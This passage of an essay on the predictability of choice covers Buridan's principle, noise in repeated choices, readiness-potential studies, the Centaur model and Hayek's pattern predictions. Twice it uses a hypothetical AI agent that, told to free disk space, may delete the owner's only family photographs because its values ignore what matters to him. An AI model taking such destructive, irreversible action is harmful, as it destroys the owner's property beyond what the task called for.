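A near tie can also stop an agent from choosing in time. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. In *Buridan's Principle*, Leslie Lamport (1984) argues that no physical mechanism can be guaranteed to choose between separate outcomes within a fixed time if its choice depends on something that varies continuously.

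To prove this, put the bales at positions 0 and 1 and the donkey at a starting point *x* between them. Let A<sub>t</sub>(*x*) be its position after *t* seconds. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A<sub>t</sub>(0) = 0 and A<sub>t</sub>(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that A<sub>t</sub> is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the starting point changes the later position as little as we like. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. There is therefore a range of starting points from which the donkey is still between the bales after *t* seconds. This holds for any *t*, including one longer than a donkey can live without food.

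A rule such as going left whenever it can't decide, which people often suggest, wouldn't help the donkey, because it would face the same problem in deciding whether it can decide. Lamport argues that noise, another suggested escape, can't rule out starvation either. He accepts that noise makes it impossible to starve a donkey on purpose, just as small vibrations will always topple a ball that someone tries to balance on a knife edge. But a donkey could still starve by accident, because random vibrations are as likely to keep a randomly placed ball from falling as to make it fall.

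Engineers met the problem in computers. When a device such as a keyboard needs attention, it sets a flag that the computer checks after each instruction. Zero volts might mean no and 5 volts yes. Because the device and the computer aren't synchronised, the computer may check while the voltage is still rising and find, say, 2.5 volts. Some of its circuits may treat this as a no and others as a yes, with unpredictable results. The computer can respond to the device now or one instruction later with little difference, as long as it settles on one or the other. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason, before their designers recognised the problem.

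The solution is to allow more time, because in a well-designed circuit the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with time. The circuit amplifies whatever imbalance it starts with, so by the growth formula its decision time is (1/*k*) ln(*a*/*e*<sub>0</sub>), where *e*<sub>0</sub> is now the starting imbalance and *a* is the size it must reach to count as a decision. Waiting for the imbalance to double once more halves the range of starting imbalances that would leave the circuit undecided, and waiting for ten more doublings cuts that range about a thousandfold. Amplification gets the circuit out of a tie quickly, but it also makes the result depend on differences too small for an observer to detect.

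Lamport applies the principle to a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing as a train approaches. A careful driver hesitates only when he has time to cross but not so much that waiting would be silly. He would be safe waiting or crossing, but he may be killed if he starts to cross and then brakes. In the paper, Lamport calls it an open question whether real accidents happen like this. In a later note on *Buridan's Principle*, he suspects that people do drive into telephone poles because they can't decide in time which side to pass. He offers no accident data, and investigators would struggle to tell such a driver from one who misjudged the distance.

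Lamport admits that no experiment could show that a decision takes unlimited time, and that his argument for continuity in quantum measurement isn't a general proof. In practice, a decision may occasionally take far longer than usual. An engineer who searches for a circuit's balance point can make it take milliseconds to settle, when it normally settles within a microsecond.

The principle adds another outcome for a forecaster to consider, which is that the person does not decide in time. Ruth's friends predicted that she would choose the publisher or the hospital. If she is still weighing the two when Friday's deadline passes, their prediction is false. She has several days to decide, so she is unlikely to run out of time for this reason. The risk is greater for a driver at a crossing, who has only seconds.

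### How much "never" covers

In the margin model, an observer with any given level of precision can't reliably predict choices within some band around equality, and at the centre of the band, the observer does little better than by tossing a coin. This is a weaker claim than the old argument that nobody can ever predict choices between nearly equal options. The model doesn't show that most choices lie in this band. If *s* is a tenth of *M* and margins are evenly spread, a tenth of choices do.

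It also doesn't show that any particular choice must stay there. An observer whose *s* was half a point would predict Ruth's choice with 98% confidence. Anyone who claims that her choice could never be predictable must therefore also claim that no instrument could reduce *s* that far. Her own fluctuations set such a limit for people who measure her average values in advance, but not for somebody who could read her internal state at the moment of choice. The laws of physics may set another limit, but we can't use the model to find it, because *s* is an input to the model. Popper's demand for accountability should also apply to opponents of determinism, who should say how much precision is achievable.

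The band can disappear when the choice is made by a computer program. A program stores values with a finite number of digits, so two unequal values can't be arbitrarily close, and somebody with an exact copy can read them without error. This applies even to near-tied words in a language model.

### Near ties that matter to other people

If Ruth hardly cares which job she takes, naming the wrong one is a small mistake for people whose stakes rise and fall with hers. It can be a large mistake for others. Suppose the margins in a series of choices are spread evenly from 0 to *M* = 100 points, and a forecaster measures them with an *s* of 10. Someone who relies on the forecasts loses whatever he has at stake in a choice when the forecast is wrong. If his stake always equals the agent's margin, his average loss is *s*<sup>2</sup>/4*M*, or a quarter of a point per choice, because the mistakes come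 mostly where little is at stake. If his stakes have the same average of 50 points but are unrelated to the agent's margins, he loses 4% of 50, or 2 points per choice, which is eight times as much.

He can have far more than that at stake in a single near tie. Suppose the hospital's only other accountant has resigned, and without Ruth it can't pay its nurses on time. The jobs still differ by only 1 point for her, but the nurses may miss their rent payments.

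An AI agent could be in the same position. Suppose someone tells it to free disk space, and it finds two folders of equal size, one with old log files and the other with the only copies of the owner's family photographs. If the agent values only free space, deleting either folder is equally good, and someone who knew its values perfectly still couldn't tell which it would delete. The options are tied because the agent's values leave out what matters to the owner.

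People with a lot at stake in someone else's near tie may not need to measure it more precisely, because they can often change it easily. If the hospital raises its salary offer by an amount worth 10 points to Ruth, she will prefer that offer by 9 points, and a friend with an *s* of 3 could predict her choice with 99.9% confidence. The owner of the photographs could tell the agent not to touch them but, unlike the hospital, which knows that Ruth is deciding, may not think of them until the agent has deleted them.

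## What experiments on human choice show

People's choices can be hard to predict because people are inconsistent or because the observer lacks information about them. To separate these two causes, researchers have offered people the same gambles more than once and compared people's choices with ratings they gave earlier.

### Asking the same question again

In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) were among the first to try to measure in a laboratory how much people value amounts of money. They relied on a postulate, associated with the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, that a person values A above B if and only if she would pick A more than half the time when repeatedly forced to choose between them.

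Suppose an experimenter repeatedly offers Ruth a bet that costs her 5 cents if she loses, and varies the prize. If she compared exact, unchanging values, she would refuse every prize below some amount and accept every prize above it. But in Mosteller and Nogee's experiment, people accepted bets gradually more often as the bets improved, as random utility models predict. Mosteller and Nogee treated a person as indifferent to a bet that she accepted half the time.

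A person may also give different answers because the two questions are not quite the same. A dollar now differs slightly from a dollar in ten minutes, and she may be more tired by then. She may also be indifferent between the options, but if we treated every reversal as indifference, we would find it almost everywhere. Counting how often she picks each option at least distinguishes a 55% preference from a 95% one.

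Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people 100 questions, each a choice between a pair of options, and asked them all again on a second occasion. They used the answers to compare several theories of risky choice, but a design like this can also show how predictable people are. If a person picks A with probability *p* each time, and her two answers are independent, her chance of reversing herself is

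2*p*(1 − *p*)

When a person's margin between two options is a tenth of her own noise, she reverses her choice on half of the repeats. She reverses on 27% of them when the margin equals the noise, and on about 4% when it is twice the noise.

The *noise ceiling* is the best accuracy any predictor could reach, given that the same person chooses differently on repeated trials. If Ruth picks A 84% of the time, a forecaster who knows nothing about what varies between trials can be right at most 84% of the time.

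The same overall reversal rate can produce different ceilings on prediction accuracy. Suppose people reverse a fifth of their answers when asked the same questions twice. If all the questions are equally difficult for them, the ceiling is 89%. If they are perfectly consistent on 60% of the questions and choose at random on the other 40%, the ceiling is 80%. Other mixtures fall in between. We therefore need to know whether inconsistent answers cluster at small margins, and testing that requires a measure of the margin other than the choices themselves.

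### Choosing between charities

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) included such a measure in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. They recruited 20 people in Pasadena, California, and analysed the results of 18. The participants first rated 50 charitable causes, then saw them in pairs and pressed a left or right key for each pair.

In some blocks of trials, participants pressed a key to choose which of two organisations they would like to receive $1,000. Maoz and colleagues call these choices deliberate. In other blocks, the choice was arbitrary, because both organisations would receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. Some choices were easy because the two organisations had very different ratings, and others were hard because the ratings were similar.

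Deliberate choices agreed with the earlier ratings 99% of the time for easy pairs and 83% for hard pairs. Inconsistency was therefore more common at small margins, as the margin model predicts. These figures compare choices with ratings, so they are not quite reversal rates, and part of the 17% disagreement on hard pairs may come from hasty ratings.

People also took longer to choose between hard pairs, averaging 2.52 seconds compared with 2.13 seconds for easy ones. An observer who sees someone hesitate therefore has a clue that the person's margin is small, even from a single choice.

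Arbitrary choices took about one second and agreed with the ratings 52% of the time, close to chance. The participants still had preferences between the charities, but these now had little effect on which key they pressed. Knowing how much a person values the options helps predict her choice only when she is choosing by those values.

### Signals before a movement

If values don't settle an arbitrary choice, an observer might try to predict it from brain activity. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to move a hand whenever they liked and to report when they had consciously decided to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the *readiness potential*, that began before the reported time of the decision. Libet took this as evidence that people had already decided unconsciously.

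Brain scans and recordings from single nerve cells later showed signals related to a decision hundreds of milliseconds, and even seconds, before people reported making it. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, a brain-scanning study, found activity building up several seconds before movements that people started without a cue. The build-up appeared in sensory and association areas as well as motor ones.

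These signals may come from a decision that is already made, or from random activity that has yet to produce one. Maoz and colleagues explain a model by the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and his colleagues that favours the second explanation. In this model, a quantity *x* stands for the level of activity. Over a short time Δ*t*, it changes by

(*I* − *kx*) Δ*t* + noise

where *I* is a steady push towards moving and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. The person moves when *x* reaches a fixed threshold. If the push is weak, random fluctuations largely determine when that happens.

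The model explains why the average signal rises so smoothly. To find the readiness potential, researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. They don't include the times when activity rose and then fell without any movement. Averaging records of a river's level from the days before each flood would show a similar rise, even if the river had often risen just as much and then gone down again. The start of that rise wouldn't be the moment when a flood became inevitable.

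An early signal can predict better than chance which hand a person will move, even if the person has not yet decided. Suppose a tally wanders at random between two thresholds, one for each hand, and the person moves the hand whose threshold it reaches first. At the midpoint, either result is equally likely. Once the tally has gone a fifth of the way from the midpoint to the right-hand threshold, its chance of ending there is 60%. Halfway there, the chance is 75%. Someone who could read the tally at either point would predict better than chance, although it could still reach the left-hand threshold first.

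Schurger and his colleagues tested their model by asking participants to push a button, sometimes at will and sometimes in response to a sound they couldn't predict. According to the review *Free Will and Neuroscience*, when participants responded quickly to the sound, a slow build-up of brain activity had often started well before it. They couldn't have been preparing to respond to the sound, so it seems that their brain activity happened to be near the threshold when it came. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, another review, states that on this account the decision to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement.

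Maoz and colleagues reasoned that if noise drives arbitrary choices but values drive deliberate ones, a readiness potential should appear only before the arbitrary ones. Their results roughly matched this prediction. Activity rose as usual before arbitrary key presses, but they found no reliable rise before deliberate ones. A different signal, linked to preparing a particular hand to move, looked the same in both conditions, so people were preparing to press a key either way.

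They then fitted a model in which two accumulators race to a threshold, one for the option the participant had rated higher and one for the other. In the table below, the gap is the difference in how strongly the model pushes each accumulator toward the threshold, and the last column divides this gap by the model's noise setting.

| Choice | Agreement with ratings | Gap in push | Noise | Gap ÷ noise |
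|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy | 99% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| Deliberate, hard | 83% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| Arbitrary, easy | 54% | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| Arbitrary, hard | 49% | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.1 |

Agreement falls as the gap shrinks relative to the noise, but this isn't independent evidence for the margin model, because Maoz and colleagues chose these settings to match people's choices and response times. The settings do show that the arbitrary condition both made the pushes nearly equal and at least doubled the noise.

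The evidence that the readiness potential occurs before arbitrary choices is stronger than the evidence that it is absent before deliberate ones. The test for its absence was inconclusive in the main analysis, but gave moderate evidence of absence after the researchers switched to a baseline closer to the key press. Five of the 18 participants showed a significant rise before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. Maoz and colleagues accept that the signal may be greatly reduced rather than absent, which would still be a problem for Libet's interpretation.

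Brain activity before an arbitrary movement may also reflect more than noise. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people skip ahead while they waited for a target to appear on a screen. In other blocks, the researchers told people when to skip. They measured the brain signal's average and its variability between trials, and found that the variability decreased. Preparation could make the trials more alike, but random paths also become more alike when researchers align them at the moment they reach a threshold, so the decrease alone doesn't show that people were preparing.

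I think drift explains arbitrary movements better, mainly because of the interruption experiment. Drift doesn't make these movements completely unpredictable. Schurger (2018) points out in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* that noise in the brain is correlated over long periods, so the present fluctuation carries some information about later ones. An observer could use that information, but it would come from the person's state just before she moved, not from anything lasting about her.

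We also can't apply these results to choices like Ruth's. In the arbitrary trials, which key participants pressed made no difference to them or to the charities. Ruth cares which job she takes, so her choice is more like a hard deliberate choice, where values still matter but noise sometimes overrides them.

### Ten thousand gambles

Brain studies use few people and simple choices. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. Each problem offered two gambles. The experimenters randomly picked one of the gambles each participant had chosen and based the participant's payment on it.

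Peterson and colleagues then trained neural networks to predict the share of people who would choose each gamble. They constrained some of the networks to follow particular theories. In expected utility theory, people multiply the value of each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results. A network based on this theory could learn any way of valuing money, but it had to combine values and probabilities by this rule. In prospect theory, people can also treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The least constrained network could use all the information about both gambles in any way that improved its predictions.

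They trained on about 9,000 problems and tested on about 1,000 others. One of their measures was how often a model named the gamble that most people preferred:

| Model | Majority preference correct |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

The unconstrained network did best because people judge a gamble partly by what they could have had instead. For example, a prize may seem less attractive beside a larger one. Expected utility theory and prospect theory value each gamble separately, so they don't account for this. Peterson and colleagues designed the "mixture of theories" after studying the network. In this model, people use one of two ways of valuing money and one of two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on both gambles. The model did almost as well as the network, and researchers can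 understand how it works.

Economists call the share of predictable variation that a theory captures its *completeness*. To calculate it, they compare the theory with a naive guess and with the best achievable prediction:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

Guessing by coin toss would match the majority's choice half the time. If the unconstrained network's 84.8% were the best achievable accuracy, expected utility theory would be 90% complete, because it gains 31.4 of a possible 34.8 points over the coin toss. Prospect theory would be 93% complete and the mixture 98%. But the network gives only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy. If a perfect model could predict every majority choice, expected utility theory would be 63% complete. We can therefore conclude from these accuracy figures only that its completeness is between 63%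 and 90%.

Some of the network's mistakes are probably unavoidable, because people can be almost evenly split between two gambles. Suppose 52% of all people prefer gamble A, and 25 of them answer the question. There is about a 42% chance that most of those 25 will choose B, and a model that correctly predicted the majority preference of all people would then be counted as wrong.

These percentages are also of little use for predicting what an individual will choose. If 55% of people choose A, a model that predicts A for everyone is wrong about 45% of them. When Peterson and colleagues fitted the mixture model to individual participants, its average squared error on new decisions was 0.058, only 8% lower than the 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

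### Centaur

Researchers have since tried to predict people across many kinds of experiment with a single model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, including memory tests, gambles and games in which people learn which option gives the highest reward. Their data set, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses and called the resulting model Centaur.

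The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored it by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to people's actual responses. Its score corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for models that psychologists designed for particular experiments and 56% for Llama before the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments the researchers compared.

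Centaur also predicted people's choices in settings missing from its training data. Psych-101 includes a task about spaceships searching for treasure, and Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version about magic carpets. They also tested it on a task with three options after training it on similar tasks with two. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised model in both tests. They had deliberately left logical reasoning problems out of the training data. They had no specialised model for these problems, but Centaur predicted people's answers better than the original Llama did.

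The comparison with the specialised models isn't quite even, because each of those models used one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur was given everything a participant had already done in the session. Its predictions could therefore adjust to a person who was cautious or tended to repeat earlier choices. Part of its lead may come from having more information about each person rather than a better account of how people choose.

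Binz and colleagues' noise ceiling analysis supports this. They estimated the ceiling for two experiments, one of which used Peterson and colleagues' gambles, and Centaur's predictions were substantially better than the ceiling in both. When Centaur had to predict each response without the others as input, its performance fell to about half the ceiling, roughly level with the specialised models.

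A model can exceed an estimated ceiling because the usual estimate treats a person's repeated answers as independent. Suppose Ruth answers the same question A, B, A, B, A, B. Each answer comes up half the time, so the estimated ceiling is 50%, but a friend who notices the pattern can predict every answer. In the gamble data, each participant answered the same problem five times, so earlier answers could easily help predict later ones.

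A noise ceiling therefore depends on what the predictor knows. The estimate is the best that someone could do knowing only the question and how often people choose each answer. Someone who also knew what the person choosing had just done, how they felt or what their brain was doing might do better, but no experiment here has measured how much better.

### Criticisms of Centaur

Predicting a person's next response is easier than predicting a whole session in advance. To predict a whole session, Centaur has to treat its own predictions as the person's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In a game that tests how people explore two options, Centaur scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8. In another experiment, its simulated players used the same variety of strategies as real players.

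*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less favourable results for Centaur in three tasks. The model predicted responses accurately when given people's real earlier choices, but the behaviour it generated on its own differed systematically from theirs. A model can predict the next response well by relying on people's tendency to repeat their last choice, without capturing why they made it. This matters for forecasts made days ahead, when the person's latest choices aren't available.

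*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of models like Centaur. It describes the data they generate as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour, and proposes using the models to try out experiments. But it also says researchers must keep checking the models against new data from people, which is sensible given the results in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

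Other critics deny that Centaur explains human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that if we judge systems only by their outputs, we can't tell one that thinks as people do from one that gives the same answers by other means. These are fair objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but they don't weaken it as evidence of how predictable people are, because a model can predict people's choices accurately even if it works completely differently from them.

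Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory that people could understand. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a hypothesis about how participants were choosing. The hypothesis was that people count the positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This strategy explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur did.

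The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. People were apparently weighing the number of positive ratings against the experts' reliability even when there was no tie. A model based on this idea fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, so what had looked like inconsistency was partly due to a mistake in the theory.

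### Theory, data and variation within the person

The product experiment is the clearest case of poor theory, which seems to be a smaller part of the problem in the gamble experiment. There, expected utility theory fell 18.6 percentage points short of perfect accuracy in predicting the majority's choice, and replacing it with an unconstrained network reduced that shortfall by 3.4 points. The improvement in predicting individuals was also small. Better models may reduce the error further.

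Missing data about the individual can matter much more. An observer who knew nothing about a participant in the charity experiment, or about which causes people generally favour, would have had a 50% chance of naming the cause she would choose. With her ratings, he would have predicted 91% of deliberate choices correctly by assuming only that people choose what they rate higher. Centaur's predictions were also much better when it was given a participant's other responses.

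Collecting more answers doesn't always solve this problem. A few dozen noisy choices may give a poor estimate of someone's attitude to risk even if that attitude is stable. When experimenters repeated their questions, some people's answers remained so noisy that it was hard to identify any underlying preferences.

Even when an observer has the right theory and knows a person's usual values, some of her choices may be hard to predict because she varies from one occasion to the next. In the charity experiment, if the ratings accurately record her usual values, this variation accounts for at most the 1% of easy deliberate choices, 17% of hard ones and nearly half of arbitrary ones that went against the ratings. The unpredictable share may be smaller, because some of the variation may follow from recent choices or moods that an observer could learn about. Some of the variation may also be useful,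 as it is for animals that randomise their moves against an opponent.

How much of human choice is unpredictable therefore depends on how hard the choices are. People choosing between charities are almost perfectly consistent when the pairs are easy, but contradict themselves on one choice in six when the pairs are hard. Sifar and Srivastava conclude that preferences are irreducibly noisy. This is plausible for close choices between gambles, but repeated choices can't show that the noise is irreducible, because an observer with more information might be able to predict them.

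It is also uncertain how far these figures apply to a decision like Ruth's. She has thought about it for days, and a job matters more to her than a gamble or a gift to charity. More thought might reduce the noise or give her more opportunities to change her mind. Researchers would need to offer her the same jobs again to find out, but she would remember her first choice.

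## Predicting ranges, patterns and outcomes instead of single choices

Ruth's friends can't say which of five jobs she will take, but they can rule out three. If near ties and inconsistency often make point predictions fail, people who study behaviour will have to accept forecasts like this one or find a better kind. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought they could predict general patterns, and Scriven thought they could say which alternatives a person might take. The philosopher Daniel Dennett predicted behaviour from goals, and later writers have applied his method to agents more intelligent than the forecaster.

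### Hayek's pattern predictions

In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), Hayek complained that discussions of scientific method drew almost entirely on classical physics. He suspected that other sciences need different methods because their subject matter differs, and that this doesn't make them less advanced. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he explained that physics advanced fastest where a few variables determine the result, whereas market prices depend on what a great many buyers and sellers each know about their own circumstances. No observer can collect all of that knowledge.

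A theory can still be useful when nobody can supply its data. Suppose people will buy *a* − *bP* umbrellas at price *P*, and shops will supply *c* + *dP*, where *b* and *d* are positive. The two amounts are equal when

*P* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b* + *d*)

An economist who knows none of the four numbers can't calculate the price, but he can predict that umbrellas will cost more if a wet spring raises *a* and nothing else changes. Hayek called this a *pattern prediction*, a forecast of the general features of a result without the particulars. Economists write much larger systems of equations for all the prices in an economy. Hayek pointed out that Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of this method, thought it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could find all the data.

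Statistics sometimes make up for missing details about individuals. An insurer doesn't need to know which drivers will crash if it knows how many usually do. Hayek adopted the mathematician Warren Weaver's idea that this works for "unorganized" complexity, where only the properties of the parts and their frequencies matter. When the result also depends on how the parts are connected, frequencies aren't enough. According to an introduction to a reprint of his 1964 essay *The theory of complex phenomena*, Hayek argued that we would learn little from statistics about a population of computers unless we also had the code they run.

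Hayek's lecture applied the idea to a ball game between a few players of roughly equal skill. We could probably predict the result if we knew each player's attention, perceptions and physical condition at every moment, but we can't find these things out, so we can't predict who will win. Someone who knows the rules of various games will still soon recognise which one they are watching and know what kinds of action to expect. Hayek conceded that such predictions are "second best", but he preferred true but imperfect knowledge to a pretence of exact knowledge that is likely to be false.

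### Missing data and missing theory

Hayek thought the main difficulty in making a prediction was finding the facts, and that computers could then easily calculate the result. Scheall (2015), in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls this difficulty the *data problem* and argues that Hayek's own methodology implies a second one, the *theory problem*. The theory may leave out something that matters, so that even complete data would not yield a precise prediction.

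Ruth's friends might have either problem. They might lack data, knowing that she cares about pay, distance and interesting work but not how she rates each offer on these points. Or it may never have occurred to them that she also wants to work near her sister, in which case they could learn everything about the other three factors and still be unable to say which job she will choose. Hayek made a complaint of this second kind in the early 1930s, when he reviewed John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Money* and objected that it contained no theory of capital. Keynes agreed that a finished theory would need one but thought that his was adequate for his purposes.

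Scheall uses *predictive degree* to mean how much a forecast rules out. A forecast that excludes every possible event but one has degree 1, and one that excludes nothing has degree 0. A forecast from a complete theory with no data falls somewhere in between. Adding data raises the degree, and so does measuring more accurately, which narrows the interval in which a quantity could lie. Removing parts of the theory lowers the degree, until too little of the theory remains to exclude anything.

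A theory can rule out some patterns of choices even without data. Suppose Ruth chooses between the publisher and the hospital, then between the hospital and the third job, then between the publisher and the third job. There are eight possible sets of answers. Her friends don't know how much she values each job. They assume only that her values are stable, that she values no two jobs equally, and that she takes the job she values more. These assumptions rule out two of the eight sets, the ones in which her choices form a cycle (publisher over hospital, hospital over third job, third job over publisher, or the reverse). If her friends learn that she likes the third job least, only two sets remain. If they also learn that she prefers the publisher to the hospital, one remains.

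*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* concludes that nobody can settle in general whether a fuller theory with fewer data excludes more than a thinner theory with more. Ruth's three choices illustrate why. Suppose a neighbour has a map and the very thin theory that Ruth always turns down a job more than an hour away if she can have a nearer one. If only the third job is more than an hour away, he can exclude six of the eight sets, three times as many as her friends exclude with their complete theory and no data. If all three jobs are within an hour, he can exclude none.

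Some facts also matter more than others. Scheall expects that an economist who knew only economics would explain a change in prices better than someone who knew every relevant subject except economics. He can't prove this, for the same reason he can't rank theories in general.

Biologists and economists often deliberately leave most particulars out of their models. *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science* (Hands 2018) connects Hayek's pattern predictions with an account of such models by the philosophers Rohwer and Rice. Their main example is the Hawk–Dove game, which models animals of one species competing for a resource. In the textbook version, the resource has value *V*, and losing a fight does harm *C*, which is greater than *V*. Hawks always fight, while doves display and retreat if attacked. Hawks gain more than doves when hawks are rare, but less when they are common,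 because they then injure each other more often. The share of hawks settles at *V*/*C*. If the harm is five times the value of the resource, a fifth of the animals are hawks, and two hawks meet in only 4% of contests.

The model leaves out differences in strength and many other things, so it can't be used to predict whether two particular stags will fight. Rohwer and Rice say it is meant to show that natural selection acting on individuals is compatible with the restraint that animals often show. That is worth knowing if someone has claimed that the two are incompatible. But showing that something is possible doesn't exclude anything, so it has degree 0 on Scheall's scale. The model becomes predictive when a biologist uses it to say, for example, that fights will be rarer in species with more dangerous weapons.

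### What a range is worth

In a chapter published a year after Hayek's 1964 essay, Scriven also rejects Newtonian physics as a model for psychology. He prefers geology and geography as models, because they have theories of limited scope and a great deal of organised information that doesn't take the form of laws. He concedes that a statement about the range of someone's alternatives has less intrinsic merit than an exact law. He still prefers such statements, because informative ones are easier to find than exact laws and are sometimes all that is available. Scriven had already compared the natural and social sciences in a short note at the end of Feigl and Scriven (1956), *The Foundations of Science and the Concepts of Psychology and Psychoanalysis*.

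How good a bargain this is depends on the word "informative". Anyone can make a true range prediction by including enough options. Information theory offers a way to measure what a range adds. If a forecaster narrows *N* equally likely options to *k*, the information in his forecast, in *bits*, is

log<sub>2</sub>(*N* / *k*)

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

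| Forecast about 16 equally likely options | Options left | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes one | 15 | 0.09 bits |
| Excludes eight | 8 | 1 bit |
| Excludes twelve | 4 | 2 bits |
| Names one | 1 | 4 bits |

Narrowing 16 options to 4 therefore provides half the information of a correct point prediction. Excluding a single option provides almost none, and even less as the number of options grows. Scriven also noticed that we can be more confident in a forecast when it gives less information.

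If Ruth's five offers seemed equally likely at first, her friends' forecast that she will choose the publisher or the hospital provides 1.3 of the 2.3 bits needed to identify her choice. The remaining bit is which of the two she will choose. In general, a range that already had a probability of *q* provides log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits. A stranger might have guessed that Ruth would avoid a boring job or a long journey. If he had already given the publisher and the hospital a combined chance of 90%, the friends' forecast gives him only 0.15 bits, though it is just as accurate.

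A forecaster can also rarely be certain of a range. Suppose he gives a 90% chance to a group of 4 options and a 10% chance to the other 12, with equal chances inside each group. If his probabilities are right, his forecast is worth 1.4 bits on average. At 99% it would be worth 1.9 bits, close to the 2 bits of a certain range. If he gives an option no chance and it happens, this scoring method gives him an infinite penalty, so he should call an option impossible only when he has actually ruled it out.

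People can act on a range without knowing which option in it will occur. Scriven imagined the United States trying to protect its cities from a Soviet missile attack. If it concentrates its defences on one city, it has a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. Its chance of guessing the right city and stopping the attack is 37.5% with two possible targets and 15% with five. Learning that only two of the five are possible would therefore more than double its chance of success. For the same reason, Scriven advised the attacker to hide the list of targets or make it longer.

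The number of bits doesn't measure how useful a range is to a particular person. For example, the agent clearing disk space might be choosing one of 16 folders to delete, including one that holds the family photographs. A forecast that narrows the choice to four folders, including the one with the photographs, contains 2 bits. A forecast that only rules out deleting the photographs contains 0.09 bits, but the owner would much prefer it.

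### Whether ranges can be refuted

A range prediction can be wrong unless the range includes every option. Hayek repeatedly said that pattern predictions could be falsified. Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* reports that he considered them fully theoretical claims, although they don't take the usual form of a law linking a cause to an effect.

Scheall argues that only a prediction of degree 1 is fully falsifiable in the strictest sense, in which one observation forces scientists to reject the theory. A scientist who could make such a prediction would know everything relevant, so she would have no excuse if it failed. But she would also have no excuse if she predicted a range instead and that failed. Ordinary scientists can always excuse the failure of either kind of prediction by suggesting that an instrument was faulty.

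Failed pattern predictions are easier to excuse in one way, because the predictions often depend on many conditions. Hands discusses the textbook claim that the price falls when new firms enter a competitive market. Among other things, the claim assumes that demand doesn't rise, the government doesn't control prices, and costs don't go up. He thinks some of these conditions may be impossible to check. If firms enter and the price doesn't fall, an economist can say that one of the conditions wasn't met.

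Hayek's own theory of unemployment has this weakness. He blamed unemployment on wages and prices that don't match the demand for different products, and said the theory would be false if, for instance, wages rose generally while the money supply stayed constant and no unemployment followed. But in the same lecture he said nobody could measure how far wages and prices were from the levels that would match supply to demand, or test statistically whether such gaps cause unemployment. A defender could therefore reply that wages must have been too low before they rose, and nobody could disprove it.

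The remedy resembles Popper's principle of accountability. A forecaster should state in advance his range, the conditions under which he expects it to hold, and how anyone can check those conditions. Ruth's friends meet this standard if they write down "the publisher or the hospital, provided that neither withdraws its offer".

Scientists can also turn a prediction about a pattern into a point prediction about something else. Researchers who study chaotic behaviour, in which small initial differences can grow large, often predict the conditions under which it begins rather than a system's exact state at a later time. The introduction to *The theory of complex phenomena* points out that the boundary between orderly and disordered behaviour is itself a quantity that researchers can predict and test. Similarly, the friends' range for Ruth is a point prediction if the question is whether she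 will take one of those two jobs.

Predicting a wide range tests a theory less strongly than predicting a single choice. Suppose a rival theory holds that Ruth will pick one of the five offers at random. The friends' range would then have a 40% chance of containing her choice, so a success would increase the odds in favour of their theory over the rival by a factor of 2.5. A correct point prediction would have increased them by a factor of 5. But three successful range predictions like this one would increase the odds by a factor of more than 15. Testing forecasters who attach probabilities to their ranges takes a longer record. Suppose a forecaster says that his ranges are 90% reliable, but only 75 out of 100 independent ones contain what happened. If he were right about their reliability, the chance of a result that poor would be less than one in ten thousand.

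### Predicting results from goals

Hayek and Scriven both hoped to rule out some actions. An observer can sometimes predict what someone will achieve while knowing very little about the actions she will take to achieve it.

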